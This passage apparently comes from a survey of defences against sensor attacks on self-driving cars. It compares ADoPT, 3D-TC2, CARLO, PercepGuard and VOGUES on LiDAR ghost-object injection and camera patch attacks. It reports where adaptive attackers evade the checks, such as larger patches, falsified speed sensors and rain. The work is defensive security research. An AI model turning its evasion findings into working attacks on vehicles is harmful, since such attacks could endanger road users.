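Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, attribute much of the trouble with box-based checks to the boxes themselves. Detectors draw boxes loosely, miss small or distant objects and report some objects that do not exist, and a check that starts from the boxes inherits all of these errors. ADoPT ("anomaly detection based on point-level temporal consistency") therefore works on the raw point cloud. It moves the points of earlier frames to their expected positions in the new frame, overlays them on that frame and looks for groups of new points with no old points among them.

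Moving the old points requires an estimate of scene flow, the 3D displacement of every point from one frame to the next. This is hard to estimate because a laser pulse that hits a car's bumper in one frame may hit its number plate in the next, so the points in the two frames don't match one to one. ADoPT searches for displacements that line up the older frame with the newer one. It represents the motion with a small neural network that has six layers of 128 units. It fits this network from scratch to each pair of frames, in 30 steps, so it needs no training data.

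The fitting minimises a loss with two parts:

L = α × L_chamfer + β × L_coherence

The Chamfer part measures how badly the frames line up. Let A be the older frame after its points have moved and B the newer frame:

L_chamfer = Σ(p in A) min(q in B) |p − q|² + Σ(q in B) min(p in A) |p − q|²

For each point in either frame, the program finds the nearest point in the other frame and squares the distance between them, then adds up all the squared distances. On its own, this measure works poorly under attack, because a ghost's points have no true counterpart in the older frame. The easiest way to reduce their distances is to move points from a nearby real object towards them. The resulting estimate breaks up the real object and makes the ghost appear to have been present earlier.

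The coherence part penalises such tearing:

L_coherence = (1 / N²) × Σ(i, j) M(i, j) × w(i, j) × |f(i) − f(j)|²

Here f(i) is the displacement of point i, and M(i, j) is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise. N is the number of points in clusters. The weight w can make close neighbours count for more, but Cho and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. They set α to 1 and β to 2.

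If all four points in a cluster on a real car move 0.5 m forward, the differences between their movements are zero, and so is the penalty. If one point jumps 1.5 m towards a ghost while the others move 0.5 m, its movement differs by 1 m from each of the other three. The sum counts each pair in both orders, which gives 6, and dividing by 4² gives 0.375. With β at 2, the jump adds 0.75 to the loss.

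Cho and colleagues also tried a loss based on a different distance measure, which accounts for point density. False positives stayed about the same, but the share of ghosts caught fell by 2.4 percentage points for cars, 5.4 for cyclists and 1.2 for pedestrians. The choice of loss therefore helps, but most of ADoPT's performance does not depend on it.

ADoPT uses ten earlier frames at ten frames a second, again giving one second of history. Fitting the motion between every pair of them would be very slow. At 0.1 s per fit, the whole history would take about 10 s. The program therefore fits only the newest pair and applies the result to older points that have already arrived at the same place. Where it finds no match, it averages the motion in the neighbouring space.

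In the last step, ADoPT checks whether the frame contains a ghost. It overlays the carried-forward points on the new frame and marks which are old and which are new. A standard clustering method, DBSCAN, groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. ADoPT then deletes every cluster that contains any old points, since something was evidently there before. The remaining clusters contain only new points, and ADoPT flags the frame if enough is left. In one example, the overlay contained 53 clusters, and deleting those with old points left only the false car.

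Measuring only the distance between the old points and the new frame would not have worked. The average Chamfer distance was 0.11 for normal frames and 0.13 for attacked ones, and the average density-based distance was 0.47 for both. A ghost is a tiny part of a point cloud, so differences between streets outweigh its effect. ADoPT's cluster score averaged 4.31 for normal frames and 35.34 for attacked ones, well on either side of its limit of 15.

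### How ADoPT compared with 3D-TC2 and CARLO

Cho and colleagues tested all three checks on nuScenes. For dense ghosts, made of up to 200 points, they used attacked frames supplied by the 3D-TC2 team. For sparse ghosts, made of up to 64 points, they created 355 attacked frames following the CARLO paper, and used only cars. The table gives each check's false positive and true positive rates per frame, in per cent.

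| Rate | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | CARLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, dense test | 4.5 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 47.2 |
| True positives, dense ghost cars | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 48.0 |
| True positives, dense ghost cyclists | 98.3 | 95.0 | 45.8 | 49.4 |
| True positives, dense ghost pedestrians | 95.2 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| False positives, sparse test | 9.3 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 47.9 |
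| True positives, sparse ghost cars | 85.4 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 54.4 |

ADoPT was no better than 3D-TC2 at catching dense ghost cars, but it produced less than a quarter as many false positives. It also caught 95.2% of pedestrians, while 3D-TC2 caught at most 56.9%. Both advantages fit the argument about boxes. Detectors box pedestrians least reliably, and ADoPT works whether or not a detector has found them.

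These rates count whole frames, so they overstate how well a check detects ghosts if it raises many false alarms. If 3D-TC2 wrongly flags a parked van in a frame that also contains an undetected ghost, the frame still counts as a success. We can estimate the effect by assuming that the normal and attacked frames were otherwise alike. With PointPillars, 79.3% of normal frames had no false alarm. Adding a ghost pedestrian raised the share of flagged frames by 36.2 percentage points, so the ghost itself set off the alarm in about 46% of the frames that would not otherwise have been flagged, compared with the reported rate of 56.9%. For ADoPT and ghost cars, the same calculation gives 97.1%, almost unchanged from 97.2%. For CARLO and dense ghost cars, it gives 1.5%.

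### Why CARLO did so much worse than in its first test

CARLO flags boxes that too many laser pulses pass through. In the original tests by Sun and colleagues, it caught about 95% of ghost cars, and at least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were ghosts. In the retest, it did no better than chance, flagging about 48% of frames whether or not they contained a ghost. Unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference, because Yulong Cao and Z. Morley Mao co-wrote both papers.

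Part of the gap comes from what each test counted. Sun and colleagues counted boxes, while Cho and colleagues counted frames, and a single wrongly flagged box makes the whole frame a false alarm. If a frame contains ten boxes and their errors are unrelated, wrongly flagging 6.2% of boxes produces a false alarm in 47.2% of frames. But this difference cannot explain the whole gap. The original precision implies about five wrongly flagged cars per 1,000 frames, so at most 0.5% of those frames would have had a false alarm, and the retest found a rate nearly a hundred times as high.

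The two tests also treated the detector's own mistakes differently. Sun and colleagues found that CARLO slightly improved normal detection because it removed some false detections, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle. With one detector, average precision on cars of moderate difficulty rose from 76.87% to 78.60%. In a frame-by-frame count, the same correction would be a false alarm, since the frame contains no attack. Detectors that produce many false detections on nuScenes would therefore increase CARLO's false positives.

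The sensor probably matters too. Sun and colleagues worked out what normal cars look like from KITTI, which was recorded with a 64-laser LiDAR. The nuScenes sensor has 32 lasers, so real cars have fewer points and 200 false points make a more convincing solid object. Cho and colleagues tuned ADoPT's settings carefully but do not describe adjusting CARLO's limits for the 32-laser sensor. Detectors are also likely to draw looser boxes when they have fewer points. Sun and colleagues traced most of CARLO's remaining misses to badly placed boxes, and Cho and colleagues give the same reason for its failures in the retest.

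The retest is good evidence that CARLO does not transfer to a different sensor and set of objects without new settings. It is much weaker evidence against occlusion checks in general, and the table should not be taken as a fair ranking of the three ideas, because one method had limits chosen on this kind of data and the others apparently did not.

### Twenty-seven alarms a minute

A false positive rate of 4.5% sounds low. At ten frames a second, a vehicle processes 600 frames a minute, and 4.5% of them is 27. ADoPT would raise a false alarm roughly every two seconds of ordinary driving. The rates in the table translate as follows for each check in the dense-ghost test:

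| Check | False positives per frame | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 27 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 118 |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 124 |
| CARLO | 47.2% | 283 |

Several of these alarms might have the same cause, such as a hedge that causes errors for half a second, so there could be fewer separate events. There would still be far too many for the car to respond to each one in a way that a passenger would notice, such as braking or handing control to a human.

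The figure of 27 false alarms a minute is also optimistic, because it assumes that the type of ghost is known in advance. Cho and colleagues required a cluster of at least 17 points with a distance setting of 0.25 for dense ghosts, and nine points with a setting of 0.75 for sparse ones. A real vehicle would have to use the looser, sparse settings all the time or run both. With the sparse settings alone, 9.3% of normal frames raise an alarm, or about 56 a minute. Running both would give between 56 and 83, depending on how often the false alarms overlap.

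The method for choosing the settings made this worse. Cho and colleagues plotted the true and false positive rates for many combinations of settings and picked the one closest to the corner where the check catches every ghost and raises no false alarms. This method treats a one-point rise in false positives as no worse than a one-point rise in missed ghosts. Because attacks are rare, a designer would accept many more missed ghosts in exchange for fewer false alarms. The curves include other combinations, but the paper's main results cover only the one they picked.

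If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring two suspicious frames in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 4.5% to 0.2%, or from 27 alarms a minute to just over one. But a check for missing history might then miss ghosts, because a ghost lacks a history only in the frame where it first appears.

### Delay, and ghosts that touch real objects

ADoPT took 2.1 s to process a frame on a server with a 2018 graphics processor. At 60 km/h, a vehicle covers 35 m in that time. A tracker that confirms objects after three matches would have passed a persistent ghost object to the planner about 1.8 s before ADoPT produced a result. Cho and colleagues cut the time to 0.7 s by merging nearby points, which left the check with about 87% of its original accuracy. They suggest that lower-precision arithmetic and starting with a partly trained network could reduce the time further. Newer hardware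 would also help. 3D-TC2 avoids this delay because it takes only 24 ms per frame.

Most of the ghosts that ADoPT missed were touching a real object. Clustering joins the two, and because the combined cluster contains old points from the real object, ADoPT removes it from the list of possible ghosts. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the vehicle has to avoid the real object anyway. That is true of a car in the vehicle's own lane, but less obviously true of one parked beside the lane, where whether the vehicle can pass depends on the exact outline.

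ADoPT may also flag real objects by mistake. Clusters can merge or lose their history when objects come very close together, or when one object passes behind another and the motion estimate becomes poor.

### Injection over many frames

Every test of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT described so far used ghosts that existed for a single frame. These are the easiest ghosts to detect by comparison with earlier frames, because all the earlier frames are clean, and an ordinary tracker largely handles them by itself. There are no published results for either check on the longer injections that an attacker usually needs to get a ghost past a tracker.

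In one of ADoPT's experiments, accuracy was nearly the same with anywhere from two to 15 earlier frames and fell only with longer histories. The clean history may explain this, because when the ghost is absent from every earlier frame, two frames expose it as well as ten. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a longer history would help against a ghost that has already been present for some time.

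Cho and colleagues propose dealing with lasting ghosts by having ADoPT delete the false points as soon as it flags them. The history would then stay free of false points, and the ghost would look new again in the next frame. They did not test this, and it would depend on catching the ghost every time, since one miss would leave false points in the history. ADoPT could also delete real objects. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van may have no usable history either. If ADoPT flags and deletes the pedestrian's points in the first frame, it will have no record of the pedestrian when it checks the second, and could flag them again. Since keeping all flagged points would give ghosts a history, a working design would need other evidence to decide which points to delete, perhaps from a camera or from the shadow checks.

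YouChange likewise lists attacks on the earlier frames as further work on 3D-TC2, and the project supplies data for testing them. The concern is that false points in past frames would influence MotionNet's forecast, so the forecast grid would also contain the ghost object.

The nearest evidence comes from *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine detectors on recordings from Waymo's public dataset with simulated ghost cars that lasted for 32 frames, or about 3.2 s. The four detectors that combine several frames were easier to fool than the other five, even though their input included earlier frames in which the road was empty. In the hardest setting, where a ghost of 500 to 1,000 points stood still like a parked car, the detector CenterPoint reported the ghost in 32% of cases when it used one frame and in 45% when it used four. A detector that uses eight frames reported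 it in 54%.

None of these detectors is a security check or was designed to test whether an object has a plausible past. Still, the result shows that giving a network earlier frames does not by itself make it reject objects that appear suddenly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training teaches the networks to accept such objects, because developers often add examples by copying cars from one recording and pasting them into another.

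They also built a memory module that predicts which space should be occupied and compares that prediction with each new frame before detection, an idea close to 3D-TC2's. Adding it to one detector raised the success rate of ghost attacks by 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points in five of six settings. Against attacks that removed points, it helped slightly in all six. The module was designed to improve detection rather than to raise alarms, so these results don't show how 3D-TC2 would perform. They do suggest that a memory module is better at compensating for removed points than at rejecting injected ones.

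In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested ADoPT on false objects that lasted for many frames but were not injected. They used real recordings in which a roadside mirror reflected the LiDAR's own pulses, producing phantom objects. ADoPT missed all 191 phantoms, and so did CARLO, even with a tightly fitting box. Reflections differ from injected points in several ways, so this result cannot replace a test on long-lasting injected objects. But it shows that a false object can persist from scan to scan without either method detecting it.

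### Objects that vanish, or were never there to begin with

Neither method checks for dropped objects. 3D-TC2 starts from the boxes that the detector reports, and a hidden car has no box. ADoPT has the information needed to detect one, because a car that suddenly vanishes leaves a cluster of old points with no new ones, but it deletes every cluster that contains old points. Cho and colleagues leave attacks that remove objects to future work.

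Even a check that looked for vanished objects would work only if earlier frames had recorded them. If an attacker hides a pedestrian before the LiDAR has recorded any points from that person, the earlier frames and the new one all show an empty pavement, and the check would find no inconsistency. This is a realistic case. In the 2025 road tests by Sato and colleagues, the interference began while the car was still too far away for the detector to find the pedestrian reliably. A history built from the detector's output would probably not have included the pedestrian. A history of raw points might have included some from the pedestrian, but only a few at that distance.

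The 2022 shadow search by Hau and colleagues needs only the current frame, so it avoids this limitation as long as the attacker leaves the shadow intact.

### Rain

All of these checks assume that a solid object returns a fairly steady number of points. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, argue that rain breaks this assumption. Raindrops scatter and absorb part of each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In the model they use, the strength of a returning pulse is:

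P = (ρ / z²) × exp(−2 × a × R^b × z)

Here ρ is how reflective the object is, z is its distance in metres and R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The constants a = 0.01 and b = 0.6 come from measurements with car LiDARs. For an object 13 m away, rain of 10 mm per hour reduces the returning pulse to about 36% of its strength in dry air, and rain of 40 mm per hour to about 9%. Some pulses are then too weak for the sensor to register. Capraru and colleagues report that a target at this distance had about 100 points in the lighter rain and 50 in the heavier.

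Reasoning from how the checks work, Capraru and colleagues expect 3D-TC2 and ADoPT to face a trade-off in rain. If the designers loosen the limits so that natural dropouts do not raise alarms, ghosts get through. If they keep the limits strict, real objects that fade and reappear set off false alarms, and ADoPT already raises 27 of those a minute, which leaves little room for more. Capraru and colleagues did not run either check in rain. nuScenes includes some rainy drives, but Cho and colleagues do not report separate results for them.

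The argument is stronger for gradual changes in rain than for sudden ones. Capraru and colleagues note that rainfall can jump from 2 mm to 12 mm per hour in less than 30 s, which by their formula roughly halves the returning signal at 13 m. Spread over 30 s, that is only about 2.5% per second, and both checks compare frames no more than one second apart. A sudden cloudburst would matter more, as would random dropouts from frame to frame. ADoPT pools ten earlier frames, which should reduce the effect of these dropouts, because a real object would have to be missing from all ten before it looked new.

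Wet roads do more damage to the single-frame checks. A film of water reflects pulses away from the sensor, and in heavy rain the number of ground points beyond 12 m fell by more than 90%. This leaves large empty patches on the road that look like shadows. Capraru and colleagues found that on wet roads Shadow-Catcher accepted ghosts as genuine objects, and the 2022 shadow search classified clusters of false points as real objects that someone had hidden. These failures began at about 10 m and depended only on whether the road was wet, not on how hard it was raining. ADoPT does not use shadows, so it should be less sensitive to the missing ground points, but no one has published a test of it on a wet road.

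## PercepGuard: checking an object's class against its movement

The LiDAR checks mostly test whether an object exists. An attacker can also make the software misclassify a real object. If the software mistakes the car ahead on a motorway for a pedestrian, the vehicle may brake hard in fast traffic. PercepGuard looks for such errors in camera-based systems by comparing each object's class with its movement.

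*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) starts from a gap in ordinary tracking software, which doesn't test whether an object's class fits its track. A patch on the back of a car may change the car's label to "person", but the track will usually still look like a car's.

3D-TC2 and ADoPT need earlier frames that the attacker has not touched. PercepGuard compares a track with patterns learned in training, so it can flag a label that was wrong from the object's first frame. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), an earlier check on video, predicts each frame from previous ones and flags the real frame if a network gives different outputs for the two. It detected over 95% of attacked frames, but those attacks were limited to small pixel changes, and Man and colleagues argue that a patch with a steady effect across frames could escape it.

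### What a track reveals about an object

A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow, and a car's is wider. When Man and colleagues plotted box positions from BDD100K, a large public collection of US dashcam recordings, cars clustered near the centre of the image and pedestrians towards the sides, more often the right, where the pavement is closer to the camera.

Movement adds further clues. A car driving ahead tends to stay near the centre. A pedestrian on the pavement may also start there when far away, but drifts to the right as the vehicle approaches. These tendencies have many exceptions, so the group trained a neural network to recognise the patterns instead of writing rules for each class.

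The network is recurrent, which means that it processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Each item is a box *b* with four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The summary *g* is the network's memory of the track so far. When the detector supplies a new box for an object, PercepGuard takes four steps:

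1. It adds one to the number of frames in the track, *t*.
2. It updates the memory from the new box and the old memory: g_new = R(b, g_old).
3. It calculates a score for each class from the new memory and picks the class with the highest score, c′.
4. It raises an alarm if *t* has reached a set minimum and c′ differs from the detector's class, c.

Suppose the network gives "car" a score of 78% and "person" 5% after the fifth frame. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the detector reports a person, but not if it reports a car. It considers only the network's top class, so it would also raise an alarm for a reported person if the scores were 40% for "car" and 39% for "person". Man and colleagues also tried a version that flags an object when the network's confidence in the detector's class falls below a limit.

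The method needs little computation because each new frame requires one update per object, and the program stores only the latest memory, not the whole track.

### Why about five frames are enough

Man and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on normal tracks after different numbers of frames. Accuracy rose at first and levelled off at four or five frames. The first box already gives the object's shape and position, and a few more are probably enough to show its direction and speed.

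The paper converts five frames into 0.17 s, assuming a camera that records 30 frames a second. But the BDD100K recordings in its tests had five frames a second, so five frames covered about 0.8 s from first to last. A vehicle at 60 km/h covers about 3 m in 0.17 s and 13 m in 0.8 s. At 30 frames a second, an object moves a sixth as far between frames as it does at five, and the paper reports no test at the higher rate.

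### Results on recorded driving

For the BDD100K tests, the group combined the detector YOLOv3 with the tracker from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*. They trained PercepGuard on hand-drawn boxes, then tested it on YOLOv3's less accurate boxes, the kind a real vehicle would have to use. The network chose among five classes: bike, bus, car, pedestrian and truck.

PercepGuard agreed with the correct class for 95% of normal tracks, a false positive rate of 5% per track. ADoPT's rate is per frame. The recordings contain about 130,000 objects in 1,600 clips of 40 s each, or roughly 120 new objects per minute. If PercepGuard judged each object once, it would raise about six false alarms a minute. The running version rechecks every object in each frame and raises an alarm at the first disagreement, so it could raise more.

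The attack tests used digitally added patches meant to make YOLOv3 label a car as a person. The patches were squares 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, in 416-by-416-pixel images. The table gives the share of successfully mislabelled cars that PercepGuard flagged.

| Patch size in pixels | Attacker unaware of the check | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% |
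| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% |

PercepGuard detected almost all attacks that weren't designed to evade it, regardless of patch size. Larger patches made adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it, more successful. The largest patch covers only about 2% of the image, but Man and colleagues note that it would completely hide the back of most cars in the dataset.

The group then let the adaptive attacker alter more than half of the image, everything except the sky. PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 42.4%. The attacker changed the label in 88.1% of cases, about the same as the 87.6% for the largest patch. The extra area barely helped the attacker fool the object detector, but it made PercepGuard much easier to evade because it gave the attacker more room to shift the car's box.

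Small errors in the boxes rarely change the class the network chooses. In a separate test, the group directly altered the boxes of 181 tracks to find the smallest change that would make the network choose another class. In over 87% of the tracks, the overlap between the altered and original boxes had to fall to 50% or less. An attacker who can alter only part of the car will struggle to change its box that much.

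PercepGuard is still vulnerable to larger changes because it gets both the class and the movement from the same camera. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies the same idea to boats but measures their movement by radar, so an attack on the camera cannot falsify both.

These tests also cover only one kind of mislabelling, in which the detector labels a car as a person. They do not measure how well PercepGuard would catch a pedestrian labelled as a car, which could be more dangerous if the vehicle expected the pedestrian to move like a car.

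### How movement helps where a single image cannot

An object labelled "person" in the centre of the image may be a pedestrian crossing in front of a stopped vehicle, or it may be a mislabelled car that the vehicle is following. A single image provides little evidence to distinguish the two, but over several frames a crossing pedestrian moves sideways while the car ahead stays near the centre.

Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME, a 2020 method that tests whether an object fits the other objects and the background in the same image. SCEME does not work with YOLOv3, so the group used another detector, Faster R-CNN, for both. PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 5%. When the group varied the confidence limit, PercepGuard also balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than SCEME. The number of objects in the scene affected SCEME's performance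 but had little effect on PercepGuard's.

The two approaches can also be combined. The group fed SCEME's description of each object into a recurrent network, five frames at a time. This combination had a 3% false positive rate and detected 98% of attacks, though the attack test included only 200 sequences.

### Adding the vehicle's own speed

A camera on a moving vehicle shows how objects move relative to that vehicle. To work out an object's speed along the road, the software has to add the speed of the ego vehicle, the one carrying the camera:

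v_object = v_ego + v_relative

When the ego vehicle follows a car at 30 mph (48 km/h) with a constant gap, the car's box hardly moves. Neither does the box of a pedestrian standing in front of a stopped vehicle. Shape is then one of the few remaining clues for telling them apart, and an adaptive attack can remove it by also making the car's box look tall and narrow. The ego vehicle's speed separates the two cases, because an object that stays a constant distance ahead of a vehicle moving at 30 mph must also be moving at 30 mph, which is too fast for a pedestrian.

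Man and colleagues gave the network the ego vehicle's velocity and the object's relative velocity, each as three numbers, so every frame supplied ten numbers per object instead of four. The network learns from examples which combinations of speed, position and shape occur in normal traffic, rather than calculating the sum above.

For this test, the group recorded 1,000 videos of 200 s each in the driving simulator Carla, in residential areas and on motorways. It divided objects into vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs, and added random errors to the speeds to imitate real sensors.

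In normal driving, the false positive rate was about 8% with or without the speed data. The group attributes the increase over the BDD100K rate to YOLOv3, which was trained on real photographs and was less accurate on simulated images.

The network with speeds detected 99.4% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch if the attacker had compromised only the camera. When the attacker could alter a much larger part of the image, it detected 96.9%, compared with 42.4% for the network without speeds on BDD100K.

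Some of the rise from 85.7% to 99.4% may have causes other than the added speeds. The network without speeds was tested against adaptive attacks on real recordings with five classes, while the network with speeds was tested against them in a simulator with three. The paper gives no result for adaptive attacks in the simulator without speeds, so it is impossible to tell how much the speeds contributed. Its abstract also reports the 99% detection rate alongside a false positive rate of 5%, but the network that detected 99% of adaptive attacks had a false positive rate of about 8%.

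### What happens when the attacker also falsifies the speeds

Tests in which the attacker could also falsify the speeds give better evidence that the speeds are useful. The vehicle's speed sensor supplies the ego velocity, and LiDAR or radar supplies the relative velocity. These tests all used the simulator, adaptive attackers and the largest patch.

| Compromised sensors | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
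| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 72.7% |

Falsifying the relative velocity reduced detection by 1.5 percentage points, while falsifying the ego velocity reduced it by 14. Man and colleagues explain that the boxes already contain information about relative velocity, because a car's box grows as the gap closes. The network therefore still has evidence from the camera when the LiDAR reading is false. An object's boxes contain much less information about the ego vehicle's speed, so the network has little else to rely on when the speed sensor is wrong.

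With all three sensors compromised, the detection rate was lower than the 85.7% that the simpler network achieved on BDD100K. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the result fits the group's explanation that extra inputs also give an attacker more ways to influence a network. Adding the speeds helps only while at least some of them can still be trusted.

The group considers a combined attack extremely difficult for an outsider, who would have to understand three systems and synchronise an attack on each. It notes that the known attack on speed sensors works only from a few centimetres away. This argument does not apply to attackers with access to the vehicle's internal network, but the group's threat model excludes them. The model also assumes that the vehicle's computers, including PercepGuard itself, are secure.

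### Road tests

Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard with real vehicles. They mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In some runs, they replaced the screen with a projector on the following car's dashboard. They displayed photographs of people and stop signs, as well as patches designed to make YOLOv3 label the truck as a person. People drove both vehicles, and the group analysed the recordings afterwards, so no driving software reacted to the false labels.

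The dashcam's GPS receiver recorded the car's speed, and the group fed this to a network it had trained on the Carla recordings. The group counted an attack as effective if YOLOv3 reported the wrong object for three frames in a row.

PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks (96%). With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. In both misses, the screen showed a photograph of a person while the two vehicles were moving at only 2 mph (about 3 km/h). This is slower than most people walk, so the label "person" was consistent with the movement. More training data would not remove this ambiguity, because cars sometimes do move at walking pace.

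The group suggests that a human driver could step in at such low speeds. A robotaxi has no driver, although a needless stop from 2 mph is unlikely to injure anyone.

The road tests did not cover the conditions in which PercepGuard was weakest on BDD100K. All the adaptive attacks failed, but the screen was only large enough for the smallest patch size, and PercepGuard had detected 98.7% of those attacks on recorded data. The researchers estimate that the largest size would require a screen of at least 120 inches, costing perhaps $40,000. Real patches also made the boxes jump around more than simulated ones, which made the attacks easier to detect. Speed limits on the route were 25 mph or lower.

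The paper gives no false positive rate for these drives. When the group trained a network on the Carla recordings and tested it on BDD100K, the network wrongly flagged 17% of normal tracks. With the smallest patch, it detected 92% of attacks by attackers unaware of the check and 87% of adaptive attacks. The group suggests training on cheap simulated data first, then adjusting the network with fewer real recordings. Without that adjustment, the network in the road tests may have raised many more false alarms than the 5% measured on BDD100K suggests.

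### Higher false positive rates in later tests

Two other groups compared PercepGuard with their own methods and found much higher false positive rates. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) ran PercepGuard's official code on several datasets in *PhySense*. It detected 95.9% of attacks, close to the original results, but wrongly flagged 23.3% of normal objects. At 120 new objects per minute, that would be about 28 false alarms a minute.

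Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, measured a detection rate of 86.3% and a false positive rate of 23.6% for PercepGuard on nuScenes. Their own method, which combines an object's appearance and movement in one network, detected 93.5% with 4.1% false positives. Its detection rate also fell against adaptive attackers, to between 76.1% and 80.5%.

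Both groups had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and methods often do worst in other people's tests. PhySense detected over 99% of attacks on nuScenes when Yu and colleagues tested it, but 91.5% when Liu and colleagues tested it with different patches and another detector. Even so, two separate tests put PercepGuard's false positive rate at more than four times the original figure, so the 5% rate may not hold for a new camera or a new set of roads. *FlyTrap* (2025), a drone study that the next section covers, also tested PercepGuard's released network.

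In Yu and colleagues' tests, PercepGuard recognised every vehicle but often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. They suggest it was biased towards vehicles because it had learned in training to associate them with boxes distorted by attacks. This implies that they trained the network partly on attacked tracks. Man and colleagues describe training theirs on hand-drawn boxes from normal driving, so the two networks may have differed in more than the recordings used to train them.

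PercepGuard also made errors when tracks had missing frames. Physical attacks often fail in some frames, and the resulting gaps made objects seem to jump. PercepGuard mistook some cyclists for vehicles because they appeared to move too fast. Detectors also miss objects in normal driving, so similar gaps could cause false alarms without any attack.

A bias towards vehicles makes the high detection rates less impressive. A network that calls most objects vehicles will catch nearly every attack that gets a car labelled as a person, even if it has learned little about how people move. It will also flag pedestrians whom the detector has labelled correctly. If the vehicle ignored every flagged object, it could ignore a person in the road. Man and colleagues therefore recommend that PercepGuard send the planner a warning rather than an instruction to disregard the object.

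Tests of PhySense suggest that size may be a better clue than movement. PhySense estimates each object's 3D size and also considers its surface texture, behaviour and relation to other objects. With all four clues, it gave the correct class for 98.3% of mislabelled objects. This fell to 83.3% without behaviour and to 70.2% without 3D size. PercepGuard measures size only by the object's box in the image, which also depends on the object's distance.

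Learned patterns also depend on where the training recordings come from. BDD100K was recorded in a country where traffic keeps to the right, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that it would be unwise to deploy a network trained on BDD100K in the United Kingdom without further training. They also suggest separate networks for residential streets and motorways, since objects of the same class move differently on each.

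### Ghost objects and displaced tracks

PercepGuard is designed to detect misclassified objects, but Man and colleagues expect it to catch some ghost objects too, and the road tests provide some evidence for this. When the screen showed a photograph of a person or a stop sign, YOLOv3 sometimes reported both the truck and the object in the photograph, which made the false object a ghost with its own track. A stop sign should not travel down the road, and PercepGuard flagged every effective stop-sign attack. It also flagged most of the photographs of people.

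PercepGuard detects a ghost only if the ghost moves in a way that does not suit its class, so a ghost car that follows a plausible path for a car would not trigger an alarm. Like 3D-TC2, PercepGuard cannot find dropped objects, because they have no boxes.

The case for PercepGuard is weaker against displaced tracks. Man and colleagues argue that a patch has to move with the object it is attached to, which would make it hard for an attacker to give that object a believable false path, but they did not test this. A year later, several of the same researchers pointed out in *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) that PercepGuard does not consider whether the attacker has falsified the movement itself. If an attack makes the car ahead seem to change lanes, the false track is still normal for a car.

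## VOGUES, and a drone study that tested both camera checks

VOGUES ("validation of object guise using estimated components") uses other evidence from the same image to look for the believable false tracks that PercepGuard misses. If an attack slides a pedestrian's box towards the pavement, the person's head, arms and legs stay where they were.

Muller and colleagues tested the older check, PercepGuard, against attacks that moved cars' boxes 200 pixels to the left or right, which resembles a lane change. PercepGuard detected none of them. It also missed every attack that removed all the tracks.

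### From body parts to an alarm

VOGUES runs alongside the ordinary detector and tracker, and processes each frame in four stages:

1. A network finds each vehicle or pedestrian and crops the image tightly around it.
2. A second network marks the object's visible parts. These can be up to 20 points on a vehicle, such as the wheels, bumpers and number plate, or the head, spine and limbs of a person. The program then removes duplicates.
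3. The program draws a box around each set of parts and tries to pair it with one of the tracker's boxes.
4. If the pairing succeeds, a recurrent network checks whether the parts have moved plausibly since earlier frames.

The third stage scores each possible pair by how much the two boxes overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

A pair needs a score of at least 0.5 to pass. Suppose a pedestrian's parts fill a box 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the tracker's box around them measures 60 by 160. The overlap is 7,500 / 9,600, or 0.78. If an attack moves the tracker's box 200 pixels to the side, the overlap is zero.

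A looser rule that only required the parts to lie inside the tracker's box would miss an attack that enlarges the box. If a parked car's parts fill a box 200 pixels wide and an attack stretches the tracker's box to 600 pixels at the same height, the car seems to block the road. All its parts are still inside the tracker's box, but the overlap between the two boxes is only 0.33.

VOGUES does the pairing separately for each class. It first compares the number of boxes with the number of sets of parts, and raises an alarm if they differ. If they match, it looks for a way to pair every box with exactly one set of parts, and raises an alarm if there is none. Each kind of falsification should therefore leave a different mismatch:

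| Falsification | Expected mismatch |
|---|---|
| Displaced track | A box without parts, and parts without a box |
| Dropped object | Parts without a box |
| Wrong class | Parts of one class where the box has another |
| Ghost object | Possibly none |

Muller and colleagues state that VOGUES cannot detect ghosts. It imitates how people recognise objects by their parts, and a projected picture of a pedestrian also has a visible head and limbs. A cruder ghost might produce a bounding box with no detectable parts, but the researchers don't claim that VOGUES protects against it.

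Because the pairing needs only the current frame, VOGUES can in principle reveal a pedestrian the tracker has never recorded, which a comparison with earlier frames cannot do.

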